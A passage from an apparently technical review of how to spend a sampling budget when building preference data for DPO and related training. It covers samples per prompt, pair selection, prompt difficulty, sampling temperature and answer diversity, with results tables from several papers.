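| 200 | 50,000 | 7.89 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 25,000 | 7.88 | 0.10 |

These scores don't establish that 200 samples is optimal. The average scores for 200 and 400 samples differ by only 0.01, and the paper gives no error bars for these runs. One of the five benchmarks, MT-Bench, has only 80 prompts, so if four of those answers had scored one point higher, the five-benchmark average would have risen by the same 0.01.

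The drop at 100 samples is larger, but the smaller pool can hardly explain it. With normally distributed scores, the best of 100 answers keeps 91% of the gain of the best of 200, and this run also had twice as many prompts, yet four-fifths of the improvement disappeared. A poor run or an unsuitable training setting seems at least as likely a cause. In a separate test with 50,000 prompts, picking them at random instead of for variety lowered the score by 0.10, so the choice of prompts mattered about as much as their number.

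The main recipe also scored 7.89 after one round of feedback, so the comparison seems to come from that early stage. After all ten rounds, it reached 8.34, close to the 8.41 of Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. Two alternatives that balanced samples and rounds differently under the same total budget reached 8.17 and 8.13.

Those differences are larger, but they are hard to interpret. Each round brings new prompts, so the number of rounds also changes how many different prompts the model sees. The budget counts only sampling, but every round retrains on all the earlier data. Both alternatives ended below 8.20, which the main recipe had reached after five rounds with half the answers. If one of them spent the same budget on five rounds with 400 samples, doubling the samples lowered the score, which would suggest noise of at least a few hundredths. Yasunaga and colleagues limit their conclusion to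 the budget they had.

### Why copying the best answer can keep paying

The ALMA results do show that pools of 200 and 400 samples can be useful for training. Best-of-n fine-tuning trains the model only on the selected answer, so the extreme rejected answers that hurt Llama-3-8B-Instruct never enter the loss, however large the pool. ArmoRM's rating of the selected answer was still rising at 200 samples, even though a different model had picked it, so that model's errors had not yet cancelled the gain from more samples.

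Copying, however, gives the model no direct evidence about which answers to avoid. When Yasunaga and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning with DPO, it was ahead after one round of feedback (7.99 against 7.89), level after three and slightly behind after five (8.16 against 8.20). DPO worked better when they paired the best answer with a random one than when they paired it with the worst.

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, found the opposite on MT-Bench. With pools of 16 answers, training on best-versus-worst pairs scored 5.34, against 5.07 for best-versus-random. Pool size may explain the disagreement. In the earlier example where 1% of answers are broken, the worst of 16 is broken for 15% of prompts and the worst of 200 for 87%. But the two projects also differed in model, judge and benchmark, so pool size is only a plausible explanation.

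Khaki and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the best of 16 answers to each prompt. With prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, this lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 5.12 to 4.84 and left its AlpacaEval win rate at 60.2%. With prompts from WebGPT, a set of factual questions, it raised the win rate to between 68% and 71%.

### Longer rankings or more prompts

The budget can also be a fixed number of annotations, as in the AEPO comparison. In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to spend 48,000 annotations. They trained two models, either by supervised fine-tuning on the top answer or with preference ranking optimization (PRO), which learns from the whole ranking. The scores are average ratings by a separate reward model.

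| Prompts × answers | OPT-1.3B, top answer | OPT-1.3B, PRO | LLaMA-7B, top answer | LLaMA-7B, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 × 2 | 52.63 | 53.78 | 54.63 | 55.16 |
| 16,000 × 3 | 54.18 | 54.67 | 55.53 | 55.89 |
| 12,000 × 4 | 55.06 | 55.30 | 56.13 | 57.50 |

Ranking more answers per prompt raised scores more than adding prompts in every comparison. For OPT-1.3B with PRO, 12,000 prompts with two answers each scored 52.78. Doubling the number of prompts added 1.0 point, while doubling the number of answers per prompt added 2.5. With an eighth of the annotations, four answers per prompt still scored higher than two for both models and both methods.

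However, the extra answers were not on-policy. The first two answers came from Anthropic's dataset, and the third and fourth came from two other models, Curie and Alpaca. Some of the gain from longer rankings may therefore reflect better answers from the new sources, especially since fine-tuning on the top answer alone gained about as much as PRO did. A reward model ranked all the answers, so the 48,000 annotations are a simulated human budget. For on-policy sampling, the result is weak evidence that four answers are better than two, and it does not show whether 200 would be better still.

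### Several pairs from one prompt

RS-DPO gets more pairs from the same samples. For each prompt, it considers all 120 pairs among the 16 answers and keeps those whose scores differ by more than a threshold. Khaki and colleagues express this threshold as a Bradley–Terry probability. At 0.85, the higher-scoring answer must have at least an 85% chance of being preferred under the reward model, which requires a score difference of 1.73. They used 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues.

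| Pairs | Number of pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best versus worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| Threshold 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| Threshold 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| Threshold 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |

The standard errors are about 2.5 points, so only the last AlpacaEval result stands out. That run did no better than best-versus-worst pairs on MT-Bench.

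More pairs also mean more training. To control for this, Khaki and colleagues cut the 12,795 pairs at threshold 0.90 to a random 10,300, and the MT-Bench score fell to 5.37. They conclude that dataset size doesn't explain their method's advantage. But at equal size, its lead over best-versus-worst pairs shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03 on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions. The control on WebGPT removed only 3% of the pairs. Neither control used the larger datasets at thresholds 0.85 and 0.80, where the number of pairs is most likely to matter.

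The threshold also shifts training towards prompts with a wide reward spread, which may matter more than the number of pairs. At 0.90, only 1% of the 1.24 million possible pairs qualify. A prompt can supply many of them if its answers vary widely in quality, but none if its answers are all alike. The method still has to generate 16 answers for every prompt, including those that supply no pairs.

### Prompts differ in how much extra samples help

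ALMA, RS-DPO and the comparison by Song and colleagues date from 2024. In 2026, several papers studied the same allocation problem for reinforcement learning. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) divides a fixed sampling budget between prompts per step, answers per prompt and number of updates, for tasks with right or wrong answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a theoretical bound on sampling error, which is lowest with one answer per prompt if every answer takes the same amount of compute.

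That result is about estimating an average, for which a new prompt adds more information than another answer to an old one. It doesn't directly apply to preference data, because preference pairs need at least two answers and best-of-n selection depends on the maximum. In the same analysis, the best number of answers per prompt is higher when prompts are long, because the model can read the prompt once and reuse that computation. This number grows with the two-thirds power of the relative compute needed for reading, so eight times the relative compute justifies four times as many answers.

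All of this assumes the same number of samples for every prompt, which is wasteful when the spread of rewards varies between prompts. Going from five samples to 20 raises the expected best reward by 0.71 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 2.0 for one prompt and 0.2 for another, the 15 extra samples add 1.42 to the first prompt's expected best reward and 0.14 to the second's. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) finds that the number of samples needed for a first correct answer varies substantially between maths questions, so it divides a fixed total unequally among them. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) extends the idea to repeated passes over the same prompts, with one budget for the whole run.

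### Preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose a measure of which prompts are worth training on. For two independent answers to a prompt x, it is the variance of the probability that one beats the other:

$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathrm{Var}\big[\sigma(r(x, y_i) - r(x, y_j))\big]$$

The mean probability is always one half, since each pair counts in both orders. If all answers score the same, the variance is zero. If the reward model assigns every comparison a probability of 0 or 1, the variance reaches its maximum of 0.25. Guo and colleagues estimate the variance from five answers per prompt. For the five answers about the blue sky, it is about 0.07.

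Preference variance is less sensitive to a single odd answer than the reward margin is. The score sets (5, 5, 5, 5, −5) and (5, 2.5, 0, −2.5, −5) both have a margin of 10 between best and worst. The first has a preference variance of 0.10, because six of its ten comparisons are ties, and the second has 0.22. But the value depends on the reward model's scale. ArmoRM's scores differ so little that preference variance is close to zero for every prompt and ranks prompts almost exactly as reward spread does.

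Guo and colleagues also prove that a prompt's DPO gradient can't exceed a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. Here the variance is computed from the implicit reward, which is zero for every answer at the start of training. Taken literally, the bound implies a zero gradient at that point, although labels from a reward model do produce one. A second theorem uses the reward model's scores but adds an error term that grows with their distance from the implicit rewards. With Skywork's scores, that term can easily exceed the maximum variance of 0.25, so the case for the measure depends on the experiments.

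In these, Guo and colleagues trained on best-versus-worst pairs from half of the prompts at a time. The table gives LC win rates.

| Model and prompts | Highest variance | Random half | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
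| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

Several of these differences are within the noise, but the order is the same in all four rows, and the high-variance half also did best on Arena-Hard each time. In six further comparisons on other prompts, selecting by preference variance scored 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than selecting by reward margin.

In another run, Guo and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's original off-policy pairs and their labels but trained on only the 10% of prompts with the highest variance. The LC win rate was 34.3%, against 32.5% with the full dataset. They call the labels human, although UltraFeedback is a dataset of AI feedback. In both experiments, selection reduces labelling or training but not sampling, because computing the variance requires five answers to every prompt, including those the method drops.

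### Easy and hard prompts

The average score of a prompt's answers matters as well as their spread. Xiao, Kim and colleagues use the mean reward of ten answers to measure how easy a prompt is for the model. Comparing these means across prompts is risky because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt. To check their measure, they had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of 800 prompts. The two rankings, each split into four levels, agreed more than 85% of the time.

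Training Tulu-3-8B-SFT on the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback gave an LC win rate of 24.2%, while equally large samples of easier prompts averaged 29.5%. For Mistral-7B-Instruct the figures were 26.0% and 28.6%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed almost no difference, at 34.3% and 34.8%, which the researchers attribute to its greater ability. They then kept only the easiest 30% of prompts:

| Prompts | Tulu, LC win rate | Tulu, Arena-Hard | Mistral, LC win rate | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
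|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4% | 38.8% | 29.2% | 21.2% |
| Random 30% | 33.5% | 34.1% | 27.9% | 20.2% |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9% | 40.1% | 31.4% | 23.1% |

The AlpacaEval gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Xiao, Kim and colleagues used that benchmark to compare shares from 10% to 50% for Tulu, and 30% did best. The Arena-Hard gains of 1.3 and 1.9 points are a fairer estimate, but they are within the noise.

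Keeping only a random 30% of the prompts lowered LC win rate by about one point for both models, and Arena-Hard by 4.7 and 1.0 points, which gives a rough estimate of the loss from having fewer prompts. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, going from five samples to 200 raised LC win rate by an estimated 0.7 to 2.6 points when the rejected answer stayed the same. These losses and gains are about the same size, which fits ALMA's nearly equal scores at 200 and 400 samples. But going from five samples to 200 on a fixed budget would mean dropping 97.5% of the prompts, not 70%. For the budget of a million answers, this favours the rows with five or 20 samples.

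### Spending a pilot share first

A pipeline can avoid generating large pools for unhelpful prompts by sampling a few answers first. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Pilot-Commit, a method for group-based reinforcement learning, where the model learns from how each answer's reward compares with the average for its prompt. If the answers to a maths problem are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them. With a success rate of p, the reward variance is p(1 − p), which is highest when half the answers are right.

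In the version with 64 answers per problem, Pilot-Commit first samples 16 answers to each of 384 problems. It drops problems with a success rate below 12.5% or above 75%, then samples 48 more answers to each of 128 that remain. Each stage uses 6,144 answers, so a full step uses 12,288. GRPO, the standard method, uses 8,192 per step because it samples 64 answers to each of 128 unscreened problems. However, Pilot-Commit needs fewer steps. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it reached GRPO's best accuracy after 1.04 million answers instead of 1.56 million.

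With 64 or 128 answers per problem, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many answers as Pilot-Commit to reach the same accuracy. With 16, it needed only 1.0 to 1.4 times as many, because the pilot used half of each problem's answers. A preference pipeline that samples only five answers per prompt would have even less room to reduce sampling.

Kim, Yang and colleagues tested only right-or-wrong rewards and describe learned reward models as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that five pilot answers give a poor estimate of reward spread, with the standard deviation typically off by about a third for normally distributed scores. A single faulty score can also make a prompt look promising.

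The developer could still use half of the million answers for a pilot, sampling five answers to each of 100,000 prompts, then keep the third of the prompts with the widest spread in reward and sample 15 more answers to each. This leaves about 33,000 pairs from pools of 20. If the true spread of the remaining prompts is 1.5 times the average, the expected best score is 1.5 × 1.87 = 2.8 average standard deviations above the mean. That is slightly higher than with 200 samples on each of 5,000 unselected prompts, and the pilot design gives more than six times as many pairs. The factor of 1.5 is invented, and a noisy pilot would lower it. The first five answers also give a rough estimate of each prompt's mean reward, so the developer could drop the hardest prompts without sampling more.

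## Sampling temperature and the performance of the trained model

Pilot sampling finds the prompts whose answers already vary in quality. Raising the sampling temperature makes the answers to every prompt vary more, without extra samples. Few published experiments have retrained a model at several sampling temperatures to see whether this helps. The best temperature was about 0.7 in one of the two main experiments and 0.9 to 1 in the other.

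### Four temperatures on Gemma-2-9B

Wang and colleagues give the clearest numbers, from tests of temperature in their method, InCo-DPO. Each answer starts with a few off-policy tokens from the stronger Qwen2.5-72B and continues with on-policy text from the model being trained. In one example, a prompt asked for an event in which "you" had made a positive impact on someone's life. The model's own answer was that it had no personal experiences, and the reward model, ArmoRM, scored it 0.08. Given the opening "A few years ago", the model wrote a story about tutoring a girl in maths, which scored 0.23. The story is made up, so it may not have deserved the higher score.

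For Gemma-2-9B-it, the opening was four tokens long, and each pair consisted of the best and worst of five answers. Wang and colleagues lowered the temperature from the usual 0.8 to 0.6 to keep the continuation close to what the model would normally write. They then repeated the training at three other temperatures.

| Temperature | Mean reward | Reward margin | Consistency weight | LC win rate |
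|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1498 | 0.0148 | 0.91 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.1498 | 0.0153 | 0.90 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.1498 | 0.0157 | 0.88 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.1497 | 0.0162 | 0.86 | 70.6% |

The margin grew by 9% while the mean reward hardly changed. Temperatures below 1 rarely produce senseless tokens, so these tokens could barely lower the mean. In the earlier example with 50,000 senseless tokens, the model samples one of them in fewer than one step in 100,000 at T = 0.8.

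According to Wang and colleagues, performance peaks at a temperature of 0.7 because answers sampled at low temperatures are too alike for the model to learn much from them, while those sampled at high temperatures match the model less well.

The win rates are too close to support this. The largest difference, 1.8 points, corresponds to about 14 of the 805 questions. If two equally good models got different verdicts on a fifth of the questions, the difference between their win totals would have a standard deviation of about 13 questions. Each temperature also seems to have had only one training run, and retraining adds more variation. The pattern across temperatures is weak evidence too, because four numbers in random order rise and then fall a quarter of the time. The test does show that no temperature from 0.5 to 0.8 was much worse than the others in this setup.

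The test is also a limited guide to on-policy data because Qwen, the stronger model, wrote the openings at every setting, so changing Gemma's temperature did not affect them. Openings probably matter a lot, since they can decide whether the model refuses or attempts an answer. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM's score for the first 100 tokens correlated at 0.81 with its score for the whole answer, though answers shorter than 100 tokens inflate that figure. In fully on-policy data, a higher temperature would vary the openings too and probably widen the reward spread by more than 9%.

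The model trained on fully on-policy data sampled at T = 0.8 had an LC win rate of 68.4%. Adding Qwen's openings at the same temperature raised it to 70.6%, and then lowering the temperature to 0.6 raised it to 71.9%. Most of InCo-DPO's advantage over on-policy data therefore came with the openings. Some of it may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for their own method but used published settings for the on-policy runs. They didn't test fully on-policy data at other temperatures.

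### The consistency weight

To measure how well an answer y matches the model being trained, Wang and colleagues use a "consistency weight", taken from an earlier variant of DPO called WPO:

$$w = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{p_t}{c_t}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_t is the model's probability for the token at position t. The term c_t is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary at that position, which equals the average probability of a token sampled from the model at T = 1. A ratio p_t/c_t above 1 means that the token is more probable than the average sampled token. The weight is the geometric mean of these ratios over the answer.

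The weight separates the model's own answers from another model's well. It was 0.91 for Gemma's answers, 0.54 for Qwen's, and 0.68 for Qwen's answers after Gemma had rewritten them. It is a poor way to compare temperatures, because likely tokens raise it and a lower temperature produces more of them. The three-token example with logits 2, 1 and 0 shows the problem. The last column is the KL divergence between the sampled tokens and the model's own distribution, which is zero when the two match exactly.

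| Temperature | Consistency weight | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Close to 0 | 1.30 | 0.41 |

The weight in the table is lowest for sampling at T = 1, even though this reproduces the model's distribution exactly, and highest for always taking the top token, which never produces the other two tokens.

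The same happens with any set of logits. In a given context, the average log probability of the sampled token changes with 1/T at a rate equal to the variance of the logits. Variance can't be negative, so lowering the temperature never reduces the weight.

Wang and colleagues say the weight ranges from 0 to about 1. For long samples drawn at T = 1, the average weight can't exceed 1, because the mean of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the mean. Their on-policy Llama-3 data had a weight of 1.01, which suggests the text was somewhat more predictable than text drawn from the model's own distribution, as expected at T = 0.8.

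The drop from 0.91 to 0.86 in the temperature test therefore comes from the formula, which gives lower values at higher temperatures. It doesn't show that answers sampled at 0.8 match Gemma less well, and apart from the borrowed openings they should match it better than answers sampled at 0.5. Models may still learn more easily from highly predictable text, but the paper gives a different explanation.

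### Lower temperatures and harder negatives

*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that lowering the sampling temperature improved the trained model's performance until the answers became too similar. The paper compares preference training with training a search engine, which learns most from wrong results that look right, known as hard negatives. A bad answer sampled at a low temperature is close to what the model usually writes, so it should be a harder negative than one sampled at a high temperature.

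They tested this on school arithmetic problems with Mathstral-7B, a model specialised in maths. The chosen answer was always correct, and the rejected one came from one of four sources: an unrelated prompt, another arithmetic problem, a wrong attempt at T = 1, or a wrong attempt at T = 0.7. The trained model did better with each successive source. Correctness determined the labels, so the comparison between T = 1 and T = 0.7 is good evidence that the temperature of the rejected answer matters in itself. The result also fits Ni and colleagues' finding that the best answers to reject contain the mistakes a model makes most often.

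For general chat, Jin and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Mistral-7B-it for three rounds at several temperatures. Results improved as the temperature fell to about 0.9 for Gemma and about 1 for Mistral. Below those values, a model's answers to the same prompt were largely identical, so the chosen and rejected answers were hard to tell apart and training was less effective. The figure captions and appendix indicate that this test used DPO, although the paper's main text names a different ranking loss.

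Llama-3-70B was the judge for these results, and its win rates aren't comparable with GPT-4's. A DPO-trained Gemma-2-2B had an LC win rate of 55.1% with Llama-3-70B as the judge and 41.4% with GPT-4.

### Why the best temperatures differ

The peak at 0.7 in the InCo-DPO test is within the noise, so part of the disagreement may not be real. The remaining disagreement still needs an explanation: Gemma-2-9B trained well on answers sampled at 0.5, while Gemma-2-2B did worse at temperatures below 0.9.

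The number of samples per prompt is a likely reason. Wang and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt, while Jin and colleagues probably sampled two, as in their other DPO runs. In a hypothetical answer, the model chooses between two continuations at each of 20 points, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1, and everything else is fixed.

| Temperature | Two answers are identical | Five answers are all identical |
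|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 0.02% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 29% |

At T = 0.7, a pipeline that draws two samples per prompt gets no usable pair from almost a fifth of its prompts, while one that draws five gets a usable pair from nearly all of them. The expected gap between the best and worst scores is also about twice as large with five samples, so they can produce the same reward margin when the scores are half as spread out.

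Another choice by Jin and colleagues supports this explanation. In their main experiments, they sampled ten answers per prompt and used loss functions that learn from several answers at once. For Mistral-7B-it, they searched temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2 and chose 0.8, the lowest, although they had found a limit of about 1 for the same model in their other test.

This is compatible with the formula for the expected best reward, which favours higher temperatures as the number of samples grows, because that formula covers only the chosen answer. With two samples, the temperature must first be high enough to produce two different answers. With five or ten, getting different answers is rarely a problem, so a lower temperature becomes usable. In larger pools, a higher temperature can help again by producing a better top answer, as it did for Llama 2 with 10 to 100 samples. Jin and colleagues saw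 a similar change on maths problems. A low temperature was most likely to produce a correct answer with one sample, but a higher temperature worked best with more than ten.

Repeated training may also matter. If it narrows the range of answers, as it probably did for Llama 2, a temperature that gives enough variety in the first round may give too little in the third. The InCo-DPO models trained for only one round. The models also differed in size, so the number of samples may not be the whole explanation.

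A test that varied temperature and the number of samples together would help settle this, but none appears to have been published for DPO. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) combines 8, 16 and 32 answers with temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, but it uses reinforcement learning. In that setting, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that higher temperatures worked better both early and late in training. For DPO, a developer could sample 20 answers per prompt at each of four temperatures, then train separate models on the first two, the first five and all 20. This would require 12 training runs but only four sets of samples.

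### Four to ten answers at a fixed temperature

Jin and colleagues did vary the number of samples with the temperature fixed at 1. Mistral-7B-it wrote four, six, eight or ten answers to each prompt, and the trained model improved with each increase, though by less each time. They used a contrastive loss instead of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{\hat r(y_w)}}{e^{\hat r(y_w)} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{\hat r(y_l^{(i)})}}$$

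Here r̂ is the implicit reward, y_w is the top-scoring answer and the m rejected answers are all the others. Going from four answers to ten raises the expected score of the top answer from 1.03 to 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, but it also raises the number of rejected answers from three to nine, so the test can't separate the two effects.

This loss depends less on the worst answer in the pool than best-versus-worst DPO does. Its gradient puts the most weight on the rejected answers with the highest implicit reward, which the model is still most likely to confuse with the chosen answer. The worst answer is only one of nine rejected answers and has little influence once the model has learned to avoid it.

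A related test used ordinary DPO on Gemma-2-2B-it. The model wrote two new answers per prompt in each of three rounds. In one version, the best and worst answers came only from the two new ones, and in another they came from all the answers so far, six by the third round. Keeping the old answers raised the LC win rate from 55.1% to 56.0% and the plain win rate from 66.6% to 72.5%. Since the length correction removes most of the gain, much of it probably came from longer answers.

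### Pairs drawn at two temperatures

A pipeline can also keep two answers from being too alike by sampling them at different temperatures. NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO*, part of its Nemotron documentation, provides a configuration that samples one answer per prompt at T = 0.9 and another at T = 0.3, then has a language model judge which is more helpful and correct. NVIDIA suggests widening the temperature gap if the judge returns many ties, but reports no training results. Jin and colleagues also describe a run that ranked answers sampled at T = 1 together with answers sampled at T = 0.5, but give no result for it.

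The model may learn to recognise an answer's sampling temperature instead of its quality. If the answer sampled at the lower temperature wins most of the time, the model can reduce its loss by preferring text that looks as if it was sampled at a low temperature. This is an inference, not an experimental finding.

The extreme case, where the cooler answer always wins, can be worked out from the formula in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* for where DPO would end up with unlimited data. For a single token, sampling at temperature T gives each option a probability proportional to π_ref to the power 1/T. If the chosen token always comes from temperature T_w and the rejected one from T_l, the formula becomes

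$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{1}{T_w} - \frac{1}{T_l}\right)}$$

With temperatures of 0.3 and 0.9 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 23.2, which is equivalent to sampling from the original model at a temperature of 0.04. The trained model would have become more predictable without learning which answers are better. Real training stops far short of this, and the answer sampled at the lower temperature isn't always preferred. If both answers are sampled at the same temperature, the two terms in the bracket cancel and the problem disappears.

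NVIDIA's configuration could also produce the opposite error. It always shows the judge the answer sampled at the higher temperature first, and language-model judges often have a bias towards one position. A judge that favours the first answer would sometimes pick the hotter one because of its position, which would train the model towards more random text. Randomising the order would stop this bias from systematically favouring the hotter answer.

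Two experiments with answers from different models give indirect support. Wang and colleagues removed the pairs in which the trained model's own answer scored higher, then always chose the stronger model's answer and rejected the trained model's. This worked worse than ordinary on-policy data. Tsai and colleagues tested three changes that each lowered the LC win rate by 6 to 10 points, one of which was to keep only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer won. In both cases, which model wrote an answer determined its label. But two models differ in style far more than one model does at two temperatures, and both rules also changed which pairs were left to train on, so I see these results as a reason to run the test with temperatures, not a substitute for it.

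### The temperature used in evaluation

A model can score higher on a benchmark just by becoming more predictable, so the problem is hard to notice. Evaluation temperature alone can change the scores. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), the win rate of a DPO-trained model on Reddit summaries improved as the evaluation temperature fell. Similarly, in *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024), a Mistral-7B model trained with the paper's own method had its highest LC win rate, about 20.5%, when it always took the most likely token.

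If a model trained on mixed-temperature pairs improves for this reason, the developer could have gotten the same gain by lowering the evaluation temperature of the original model. To check, they could test both models at several temperatures and compare the best result of each. Any remaining improvement can't come from lower randomness alone. The effect also depends on the training method. In the same experiments on Reddit summaries, a model trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, did worse at lower evaluation temperatures, probably because its training used T = 1.

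A pipeline that needs more variety can also change the temperature within each answer. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) splits generation into a statement of intent followed by the response. In its tests with DPO instruction tuning, sampling the intent at a higher temperature than the response gave higher rewards at the same diversity than using one temperature for both. The gain exceeded 25% at some levels of diversity. If both answers in a preference pair were sampled with this same scheme, temperature would not indicate which one was chosen.

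## How much diversity more samples and higher temperature add

Drawing more samples and raising the temperature both make the answers to a prompt more varied, but not all variety is useful for preference training. Papers on diversity use the word for differences in wording, in meaning and in reward. Suppose the prompt asks how fast a train is going if it covers 60 km in an hour and a half, and one answer is "60 divided by 1.5 is 40, so 40 km/h". Three other answers differ from it in different ways:

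| Other answer | What differs |
|---|---|
| "40 km/h, since 60 divided by 1.5 is 40." | Only the wording |
| "It covers 20 km every half hour, so 40 km/h." | The method, and so the wording |
| "60 divided by 1.5 is 45, so 45 km/h." | The result, and so the reward |

A preference pair needs a difference in reward that reflects a real difference in quality. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the last answer is the only one that can form a pair with the original. A learned reward model rarely gives two texts exactly the same score, so it would label the other two pairs as well, and DPO would train the model to prefer one phrasing or method over another.

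### How researchers measure diversity

Self-BLEU measures how much the answers' wording overlaps, by averaging the overlap in short word sequences between each answer and the others. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical answers. By this measure, the wrong answer about the train would be nearly a copy of the right one.

To measure how much answers differ in meaning, researchers often represent them as vectors (embeddings), like those in AEPO, and average the similarity over all pairs. *Intent Factored Generation* introduces another measure, relaxed semantic entropy. A language model judges whether each pair of answers is similar, similar answers form groups, and the score is the entropy of the group sizes. Eight answers score 0 if they form one group and 1.39 if they form four groups of two. The grouping can understate variety, because if A resembles B and B resembles C, all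 three share a group even when A and C have little in common.

The simplest measure of reward diversity is the reward spread. When each answer gets several scores, such as one per test, those scores form a reward vector, and researchers can count the distinct vectors or average the distances between them.

Incoherent text can distort these measures. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, found that distance between embeddings kept growing as higher temperatures degraded the text, while a language model judging the variety of content rated answers from the highest temperatures as less diverse. *Intent Factored Generation* also found that neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as judges, reliably picked the better answer when one or both no longer resembled natural language. Using such a judge to label samples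 from very high temperatures could therefore produce unreliable preference pairs.

### Fifty answers from one aligned model

At ordinary temperatures, an aligned model's answers to the same question have very similar meanings. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended questions, at T = 1.0 and top-p 0.9. The average similarity between a model's answers to each question exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the 1,250 answers formed two visible clusters, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

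T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and top-p removes unlikely tokens, so Jiang and colleagues overstate when they call these settings maximally aggressive. But they also tried T = 2.0 with min-p sampling, which discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, and the share above 0.8 was still 61%.

More recent work supports this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 50 answers per prompt from each of 38 models and found that repeated answers stayed close together for every model. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) analyzed about 1.1 million generated poems and found that what a model tends to repeat depends on its family, its size and the prompt.

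Similar answers can still differ in quality. Sharing a topic also makes answers to the same question more similar, whoever writes them. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues note that this isn't a matched baseline. A fairer comparison would use 50 people's answers to the same question.

Even when a model writes two different good answers, the preference label may be unreliable. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments per example and found that reward models matched human ratings less well when answers were of comparable quality but people's tastes differed.

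### Why preference training narrows the answers

Slocum and colleagues trace the loss of diversity to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If a share p of people prefer answer y to the only alternative, the model that maximizes the RLHF or DPO objective gives it a probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the two answers were equally likely before training and 80% of people prefer the first. The trained model would give that answer 80% of the time with β = 1 and 99.9999% of the time with β = 0.1. Real training stops short of this optimum, but typical values of β, between 0.01 and 0.1, still push the model strongly towards the majority's choice.

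Their remedy, soft preference learning (SPL), changes the DPO loss so that one coefficient, α, multiplies the trained model's log probabilities and another, β, multiplies the reference model's. When the two are equal, SPL is ordinary DPO. When α is larger, training ideally produces the DPO model's distribution at temperature α/β, with the temperature applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. This flattens the distribution but keeps whole answers in the same order of probability, which token-level temperature doesn't guarantee.

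When prompted for a two-sentence story about a doctor, the DPO model often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. Sampling it at T = 1.4 produced more variety but also many strings that weren't words. SPL with α/β = 2 increased variety and damaged the text much less.

### Repeated solutions and the limit on temperature

Slocum and colleagues also tested how diversity affects best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and the harder MATH dataset. They trained a 7B Mistral model with DPO or SPL and sampled up to 128 solutions per problem. Of the 128 solutions, 30% to 40% repeated earlier ones. SPL produced 17% more unique solutions than DPO on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH.

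The table gives the share of hard GSM8K problems with at least one correct solution.

| Solutions per problem | DPO, T = 1 | DPO, T = 1.1 | DPO, T = 1.2 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 16 | 16.9% | 16.4% | 7.6% | 16.3% |
| 64 | 38.0% | 41.1% | 17.8% | 42.4% |
| 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 21.7% | 58.3% |

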